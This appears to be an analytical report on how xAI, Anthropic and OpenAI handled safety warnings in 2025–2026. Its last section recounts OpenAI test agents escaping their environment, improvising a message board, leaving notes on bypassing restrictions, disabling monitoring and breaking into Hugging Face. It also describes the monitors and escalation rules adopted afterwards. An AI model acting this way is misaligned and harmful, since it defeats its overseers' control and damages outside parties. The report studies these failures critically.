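After the July posts, Kim moved full-time to the AI safety team. For most of 2025 the team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, compared with dozens on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals.

Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight describe Ba as openly hostile to safety work. They allege he said that "AI safety is useless" and that, because AI would kill everyone anyway, he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. They also allege that in August, Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid testing that European law required, and that Musk had to intervene. If so, Musk's habit of stepping in made that release safer.

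Kim had no difficulty getting his findings to senior people. In August he sent the legal department a report on racial discrimination in Grok, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September he briefed Musk, who allegedly complained that Ba could not name any rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. Kim and Hendrycks planned a demonstration for the company's leaders the following week.

On Monday evening Ba fired Kim, saying the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Ba had Kim end the call. Kim messaged Musk that night to ask for his job back and received no reply. Most of the safety team later left, according to the complaint.

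On this account, Kim's direct access to Musk did not protect him from his own manager. Colleagues could see that he was dismissed on Monday despite briefing Musk on Friday, which suggests how a chilling effect might arise. But the reason for the firing is disputed, and Kim himself alleges a second motive, that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting. Hendrycks could support much of Kim's story, but he directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit where Kim is now president, according to Kang (2026) in *xAI Safety*.

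Kim repeated his claims at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior government relations manager at SpaceX, told the council that she did not know about the incident. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said afterwards that she believed Madrid was lying.

### The image features behind the January 2026 scandal

The third decision was a series of smaller ones, and staff at both companies foresaw the problem. In spring 2025, xAI asked members of Grok's training team to sign a waiver acknowledging that they would see sexual and other disturbing material. The company had previously told several teams to skip such content so that Grok would not learn to make it. By summer it had changed this rule, and one person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This person often saw users ask Grok to "undress" someone and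 estimated that it complied about 90% of the time.

During these months Musk promoted a new measure, "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to Grok. It had the same weakness as OpenAI's count of returning users. xAI also released an anime-style companion called Ani and instructed it to be possessive, jealous and sexually suggestive. Barak thought the companions were designed to amplify the worst existing problems of emotional dependence.

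At X, safety staff repeatedly warned managers, in meetings and messages, that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X's existing filters mostly compared uploads with a database of known abuse images, so a newly generated picture would not trigger them. Two people told the Post that X's safety teams struggled to find out which xAI team to contact. A company with few layers of management may still handle warnings badly, because without clear responsibilities even a determined employee may not know whom to warn.

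The public had also warned the company in June, when a post on X about Grok undressing women received more than 27 million views. In September, Business Insider reported that twelve xAI workers had encountered large amounts of explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse images (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*, 2025). In early December, three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving. None gave a reason, according to Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*.

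That month xAI built its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

Unlike with the July posts, managers at X had received the warning in this case. It is less clear whether it also reached Musk, or what he or anyone else said in reply. Siddiqui and colleagues write that the company ignored the warnings, and neither Musk nor xAI answered their detailed questions. Musk said publicly that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that it would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that if hostile prompts led to something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

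The launch went well by the measures Musk was promoting. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same part of December, and the app entered Apple's top ten. Musk posted about the rising usage as criticism grew.

### Who left in February 2026, and why

At least 12 people announced between 3 and 11 February 2026 that they were leaving xAI. They included two co-founders, Ba and Tony Wu, and with their exits half of the twelve founders had left. TechCrunch's *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* counted at least 11 departing engineers in addition to the two co-founders. A safety researcher also resigned publicly from Anthropic in the same period.

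Two former employees, speaking anonymously to The Verge, made the harshest comments about safety. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". The other said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship, according to Futurism. At least one of the two had left before the week in February when a dozen people departed, so their comments cannot explain those departures.

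People who explained their departures publicly gave other reasons. Vahid Kazemi wrote that all AI labs were building the same thing and called it "boring". Another wanted to work on accelerating science, and a third was starting an AI infrastructure company with former colleagues, as The Verge reported in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. The merger with SpaceX had also made it a good time to leave. Entrepreneur's *Half of Elon Musk's xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company* describes the founders' exits as amicable and notes they could expect a large windfall and easy fundraising for new companies.

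Some of the departures were involuntary. Musk attributed departures to a reorganisation to improve "speed of execution", in which "unfortunately we had to part with some people", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

Ba is a particularly poor example of someone leaving over safety. He thanked Musk warmly, and the Financial Times linked his resignation to tension over demands to improve the model's performance, according to Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026). If Kim's allegations are true, Ba's resignation removed the company's most powerful opponent of safety work. The loss of three safety leaders in December, before the scandal, is more worrying, although they did not publicly explain why they left.

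The anonymous sources and Kim disagree about Musk. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba failed to carry out his orders. Plaintiffs rarely defend the owner of the company they are suing, which gives this part of the complaint some credibility, but it also helps Kim argue that Ba was breaking the rules. Musk may have wanted tests for weapons risks while opposing limits on offensive or sexual content. Kim himself writes that Musk wanted Grok to reject anything Musk saw as "woke". But Musk was constantly in the office and could change Grok's answers overnight, so if he wanted a larger safety team during 2025, he was better placed than anyone to get one.

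### Few rules and fast correction

There is a serious argument for the way xAI worked. A company that lets engineers make changes freely will make more errors, but it may also correct them sooner than a company with many committees if users can see the system's instructions and complain. After the February 2025 prompt change, Babuschkin defended xAI's openness about its prompts and how quickly it had reversed the mistake. After the July posts, xAI published Grok's new system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. This openness was valuable because the record of past prompts let the New York Times measure their political effect.

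The approach worked fairly well for the antisemitic posts, which xAI stopped within a day, but badly for the images. X announced restrictions in January, about seven months after the widely viewed complaint in June. Managers probably did not treat the requests as a bug while the company was training Grok on sexual material. Nobody can recall the pictures that have already spread, and the same problem would be far worse with the weapons instructions that worried Kim.

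During the scandal, xAI first limited image generation to paying customers, which critics saw as profiting from the abuse. X then said it would block users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The Post later found that people in the United States could still make such images in the app. In a letter to a Senate committee, xAI described its child safety efforts, including adding users' IP addresses to its reports of abuse material so that investigators can locate those users.

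California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. The Commission said it was investigating because the risks "seem to have materialised", but this was not a final ruling. Victims have also sued. In one case, according to KQED, the two sides have been arguing over whether X's terms of service bind the plaintiffs, and the judge has allowed the plaintiffs to use pseudonyms.

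xAI also began recruiting for its AI safety team and advertised new safety jobs, including one for an engineer to build systems that detect abuse and protect children. By mid-March only two of the twelve founders remained, according to Miller (2026) in *Elon Musk Restructures xAI Amid Key Departures and Upcoming IPO*. More staff would help with the shortage that the Post described. They would have more influence if xAI also decided whom X's safety teams should call and who, apart from Musk, could hold back a launch.

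## Anthropic's safety commitments under competition, 2026

At xAI, the amount of safety work depended heavily on what one owner wanted. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, made safety part of its purpose, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading developers. If competition has weakened safety deliberation even there, sincere leaders are not enough to protect it.

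### The case for careful developers at the frontier

Anthropic was founded on the assumption that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not careful people take part. It argues that careful developers should therefore be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and show that safeguards are practical. Anthropic also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards.

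In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but did not release it because it wanted more safety testing and hoped to avoid starting a dangerous race, according to a Wikipedia article copied by PrivacyTools. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. This supports the assumption that others will go ahead when only one company holds back.

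The standard objection is that a careful company at the frontier still adds to the competition. Its models push rivals to respond, and it must attract customers and investors to keep up. Some critics think Anthropic's founders sped up AI development from the beginning and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. Any developer can also convince itself that its rivals would be worse.

The disagreement depends partly on how much competition raises the risk from each developer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds very powerful AI first, and a careful one has a 5% chance. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of getting there first, the risk falls to 12.5%. But if the competition makes both developers hurry, their risks might rise to 30% and 10%. The overall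 risk is then 20% again, so joining has not reduced it.

The founding argument therefore depends on how much a careful company speeds up its rivals and how careful it remains under pressure. Nobody can measure Anthropic's effect on its rivals with much confidence. Its own conduct is easier to examine because it put its promises in writing and then changed them.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

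The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. In May 2025 it activated the third level, ASL-3, which included automated filters to block dangerous questions and answers. It left the higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what they would require.

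Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce the required safeguards in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that this promise had an exception. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

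That exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise was firmer than it was. A commenter under an online post about the later revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to hold the company to the promise. The employees had contrasted it with vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities, which many of them denied the company had ever given.

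### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. But protecting its models from theft by the most capable states is now mainly a recommendation for the industry, one that Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

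Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

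The commitments do not cover a close race against a developer with weak safeguards. Anthropic considers such a race likely enough to prepare for, and production pressure would be greatest during one. The company can still choose to slow down, but an employee who wants a delay can no longer cite a rule that requires it.

In place of the old promise, Anthropic introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding goals that the company will grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. They also cover some models that only employees use. Anthropic must acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant, even if it believes the model adds little risk beyond that from competitors' models.

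The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on these reports. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. This requirement makes it harder to use competition as an excuse for haste, but it applies only when executives admit how much they are relying on the comparison.

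The revised policy also lets staff report possible violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on complaints, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. It also shares the unredacted Risk Reports with most of its staff, who can object if the public version leaves out something important.

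### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company gives a similar explanation in its policy, saying that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research.

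Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous capability would persuade governments and other companies to act, but tests for such capabilities rarely gave a clear answer, and governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards it had envisaged for later models might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

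Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had spent about a year pushing for the change. He thought the old policy had done some good by making busy teams across the company cooperate on the ASL-3 filters. But preparing for the next level was going badly. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve the necessary security by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or accepting similar delays.

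He also thought the old rules put "distortive pressure" on the company's risk assessments. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank's risk department changed its model's assumptions after a worrying result. A strict rule can improve safety deliberation by giving objections force, but it can also corrupt deliberation by discouraging honest findings.

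Karnofsky disagrees with Kroll and colleagues, who advise agreeing in advance which objections will stop the work. He argues that AI changes too quickly for companies to write good binding rules years ahead, and that people should not be afraid to admit a rule was a mistake. This argument is reasonable against detailed technical requirements, but less convincing against a general promise not to impose unacceptable risks, which does not become outdated when the technology changes. Karnofsky would answer that such a promise does little good if only one developer keeps it.

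Karnofsky and Anthropic gave somewhat different reasons for the change. Anthropic wrote that a collective action problem had driven it, whereas Karnofsky wrote that he did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and that his main motive was to correct design flaws. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for this.

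### How critics interpreted the change

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treated the revision as a matter of trust and asked whether Anthropic had broken promises. Critics had made related complaints before, including in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (May 2025), which nevertheless acknowledged that the company had mostly avoided scandals.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, but they became more positive after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. It is required to bring in outside reviewers only if a report covers a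 highly capable model and is heavily redacted. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals, since it could keep that promise whatever its competitors did.

They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, which Anthropic counts among the policy's successes, and companies that copied its stricter rules may also copy the looser ones.

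By the standard applied to other companies, Anthropic's commitment gave way to competition. Google lowered its fairness threshold because a rival had launched a chatbot, and OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its rules if a competitor released a dangerous model first. Anthropic's reasoning in February was close to OpenAI's. Unlike Google, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it handled the change more openly than OpenAI handled its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team, whose members never learned how the company was counting the 20%. But Anthropic dropped its promise before the promise had required a pause, so nobody found out whether the company would have kept it.

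The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more versions after February, the last dated 8 July. Anthropic publishes a record of the changes, and frequent updates can correct mistakes quickly. But they also make it harder for employees to know which rule applies, a problem that a former OpenAI employee described at that company.

### Time pressure in Anthropic's own documents

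Anthropic has acknowledged several times that its safety work could not keep up with its models. The clearest example is in its explanation of the February revision. Its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

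If a good study takes longer than the time between models, a company has to release less often, accept the uncertainty or assume that the model is dangerous. This differs from the problem of the week of tests before GPT-4o's launch, which OpenAI could have eased by moving the date. For biological weapons, Anthropic assumed that its model was dangerous and activated ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky wrote more than nine months later that the company still lacked compelling evidence of high risk. The precaution may prove unnecessary, but it shows that Anthropic was willing to accept the burden of a safeguard without proof that it needed one.

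Anthropic had earlier admitted that its own policy created a rushed testing schedule. The policy at first required it to repeat its full assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. Anthropic found that this forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones, and in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. This gave testers more time for each assessment but also let a model improve for longer before the next one.

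Karnofsky described a similar conflict over computer security. Some colleagues believed ASL-3 required Anthropic to stop even its own technically sophisticated employees from stealing a model they were authorised to use, while others thought it required less. He considered the stricter goal unrealistic "for the amount of time we ended up having". He also worried that by focusing on a few prominent measures, the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements. Employees disagreed about what a central safety standard meant while they were trying to meet it, which is troubling.

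Anthropic also undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, after undesirable behaviour appeared. Three days is a small loss, so the decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required a delay of several months. But Anthropic could have kept the training and tried to correct the behaviour later. OpenAI, by contrast, treated release as the default and went ahead with the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

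### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Sharma left Anthropic on 9 February 2026 after about two years there. He studied the causes of sycophancy, helped deploy defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and wrote one of the first safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. He later posted his resignation letter on his blog under the title *Why I Left Anthropic*.

News coverage concentrated on his warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons. His remark most relevant to safety deliberation was that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in wider society and in the pressures people faced at Anthropic.

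Sharma's letter praised his colleagues' kindness, integrity and willingness to make difficult decisions, and it did not accuse Anthropic of ignoring a particular danger. He was especially proud of recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms" meant to help the company live up to its values. Someone at Anthropic therefore let him work on the problem he was complaining about, a better experience than that of the Google employee whose managers said fairness work interfered with a "real" job.

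In a footnote, Sharma wrote that he had described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about planning for "ambiguous and high-risk worlds" and the other about strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. He wanted to share them, but confidentiality agreements prevented him. The documents would be much better evidence than the letter, because he wrote them for colleagues who could check his claims.

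Anthropic's rules on employee agreements would not obviously have helped Sharma. In the policy published two weeks after he left, the company promised not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism, in a way that discourages people from raising safety concerns publicly. He was free to criticise Anthropic, and did, but he could not show people the evidence behind his criticism. Although companies have good reasons to keep many documents secret, secrecy here leaves outsiders with a vague complaint they cannot assess.

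### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pre-training, the first stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". In the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Huamani writes that Coxon accused the companies of caring more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

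He distinguished between the two companies. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". According to the longer quotations in Calcalist, Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. This reasoning is Anthropic's founding argument, which he no longer accepted.

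His interviews were more measured than his post. He told Axios, for its *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future because, he said, a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, but had concluded that no company could develop such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

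Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as an attempt to raise the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. A greater limitation is that he spent only four months at Anthropic. That is enough time to learn how colleagues talk about the race, but he may have seen few decisions about whether to release a model, and his job was to train models rather than review their safety.

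Journalists criticised Coxon for being vague. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, pointed out that he had published no emails or examples of leaders disregarding a warning. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". The criticism is fair if his post is supposed to prove misconduct, but he objected to the strategy that Anthropic openly defends, and he did not need secret documents to do that. His resignation is therefore weak evidence that warnings get lost at Anthropic, and better evidence that people there can recognise a danger, discuss it and still feel unable to stop.

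### The response from colleagues and the company

Two of Anthropic's research leaders publicly supported much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, but stressed that the risk from current models was low. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

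Samuel Marks, who had called xAI's release of Grok 4 reckless, later wrote in a personal capacity about his own employer's industry. He said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

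Hubinger's support was only partial. Coxon thought Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, but Hubinger thought it was doing its best in a bad situation, and he stayed. Karnofsky had disagreed with Coxon's conclusion more directly in February, arguing that it would not be good for Anthropic to slow down alone.

These posts are some of the best evidence of open debate at any of the companies. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June and was reportedly aiming to complete it as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Employees who feared punishment would have had a strong reason to keep quiet then. Karnofsky also criticised the old policy and the impression Anthropic had given of it, which is further evidence that staff can disagree in public.

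All three are prominent, though, and a junior tester may feel less secure. Anthropic's leaders also warn about catastrophic AI, so an employee who repeats the warning is not contradicting them. Arguing that a specific model should miss its launch date would take more courage, and none of these accounts describes anyone doing that. Bard's reviewers did recommend against a specific release, which is a harder test of whether a company tolerates dissent.

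An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's risks. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the spokesperson also supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to coordinate the pace of its releases. The company also cited its scaling policy, which City AM described as setting out when to slow development. Since February, that has been true only of the two situations in which Anthropic still promises a delay.

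City AM also cited a *Financial Times* report that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had not received access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Early access would have let outside experts look for problems while Anthropic could still delay the release.

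## OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI employees had noticed agents getting around their restrictions in late May, more than six weeks earlier, and others noticed it in June. When leaders had to decide in early July whether the tests could continue, they did not know an important part of what these employees had found.

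OpenAI says that some of the warnings before the Hugging Face incident did not reach the people making the decisions. With Bard and the GPT-4o update, outsiders cannot tell how much of the warning reached them. Most of the evidence about the Hugging Face incident comes from a technical report and a shorter summary that OpenAI published on 26 August, which both describe the agents in far more detail than the people.

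### What employees saw and did

On 26 May, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep off the internet got online. Around the same time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw some of this forbidden access. The team also saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on one of the company's servers. OpenAI does not say which team this was, how the team interpreted what it saw, or whether it told anyone.

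One team at OpenAI knew in late May, but its knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. Some news reports, including Metz and Stone's for Bloomberg and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, concluded more broadly that OpenAI "knew".

The second warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They found that agents in the test were using the message board and moving through the network, and advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

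Their advice is easier to understand given that ExploitGym requires models to hack, so an alert about hacking could look like a sign that the test was working. OpenAI does not offer this or any other explanation. But the responders had also found separate agents communicating in a way nobody had planned, which was a reason to get another opinion.

A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the server, which went down late on 4 July. An alert the next day led to a formal security response. Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the server's software. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker. The response was quick and fairly thorough for an ordinary break-in.

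OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. It says the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Rebuilding the server had also wiped the board. The next day the agents got online again and began building a new one.

The missing information mattered because some of these agents ran on a model that had been trained while the first board existed. OpenAI thinks this kind of training probably made a message board a more obvious idea to the model. A leader who knew about the board could have asked whether the model had learned a bad habit that repairing a server would not fix. But the leaders did know enough to worry. They revoked the agents' credentials, so they evidently understood that AI agents were involved in a serious compromise, and they still restarted the tests within two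 days. They might have done the same with all the information.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. On Sunday 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems, and staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. By then Hugging Face had called in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

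All three security alerts came on weekends, the second during the Independence Day holiday. Companies usually have fewer people on duty then, but neither document discusses staffing. OpenAI was also partly lucky to get the 19 July alert. The blog post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that the agents triggered it by attacking OpenAI itself. If they had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

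### OpenAI's account of its mistakes

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out the difference, which matters because "should" admits a mistake, while "could" describes a missed opportunity. The summary also lists weak escalation among the causes of the incident.

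Neither document explains the weakness. OpenAI wrote in August that it was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" that had shaped its response before the incident. It had published a timeline of the agents' actions, accurate to the minute, but had not yet explained why employees had not passed on what they saw. When a departing employee criticised its safety culture in October, the company pointed to expanded work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring, according to Mint. These measures may well help, but they do not explain what went wrong among its staff.

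Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period began on the day the tests resumed and excluded the sighting in May, the decision in June and the response to the outage. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and praised OpenAI for sharing them. A comparable set of employees' messages from May and June would be much more useful for understanding safety deliberation.

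Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep certain information about their agents and give it to investigators on request. To investigate an escalation failure, investigators would also need the on-call staff's notes, the names of the people they consulted and any instructions on when to stop a test. One method used in aviation sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, working conditions, supervision and the organisation. OpenAI has described the first two at length but said little about the other two.

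OpenAI's new rules are some indirect evidence of what it thinks was missing. The company is defining which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and page researchers and security engineers when they detect dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

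OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been useful, but people had warned the company more than six weeks before the breach, and on 27 June an automated alert reached staff, who understood roughly what was happening and let it continue. The new default, which stops a run unless someone can show that it is safe to go on, is therefore a bigger improvement than faster detection. Whether it would have changed the June decision depends on how OpenAI would have ranked that alert and on what counts as "false", since the alert was accurate but the responders did not think it was serious enough.

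### Why the warnings went no further

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says such behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Nobody who saw one agent post a note in May could have been expected to predict an attack by hundreds of agents.

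But employees did not have to predict an attack to report that agents had got onto the internet without permission. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) points out that researchers had warned for years about incidents of this kind. On 19 May, a week before the first sighting, METR published a review, in which OpenAI took part, of the risk that agents inside AI companies might start operating without permission. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-made summary, the review covered 44 incidents of misbehaviour and found that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to do this on a small scale. Novelty is also a weak excuse for not escalating something, since employees usually have more reason to tell a manager about a strange event than a familiar one.

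Earlier incidents had reportedly occurred inside OpenAI too. The Decoder relays a Reuters report that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to bypass internal restrictions, and that models had shut down monitoring systems during tests. An anonymous employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of test environments before "and we always try to patch them".

This looks like the normalisation of deviance. If models often escape and somebody fixes the flaw each time without visible harm, the next escape seems routine. Habit would explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, and why OpenAI patched the server in July and carried on. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one unnamed employee's remark and the way staff behaved. OpenAI could test this explanation by disclosing how often responders had stopped a test after earlier escapes.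 If they usually had, the June decision was an individual misjudgement.

Divided responsibility is a better-supported explanation, and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. The company says that recognising this kind of behaviour can take expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. In July it handled the problem as a security break-in. Security engineers are good at finding and closing holes, but an alignment researcher would have been more likely to ask why the agents were looking for them and what they had learned in training. OpenAI's need to clarify who can stop a run also suggests that not everyone knew. Similarly, X's safety staff had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact about Grok's images.

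The reported break-up of the preparedness team came too late to explain the events of May and June, and OpenAI denies it. In The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson says the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to one head of safety, Saachi Jain. The 2025 reorganisation, which spread preparedness work across several teams, is a better-timed example of divided responsibility, though no source connects it with the missed warnings.

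OpenAI's rapid growth could have made matters worse. French-Owen thought it had disrupted communication and reporting lines. Safety teams and their leaders have also changed often. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* lists departures since 2024 and notes that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. But this explanation remains a guess, because nobody has reported that the team in May tried and failed to find someone to tell.

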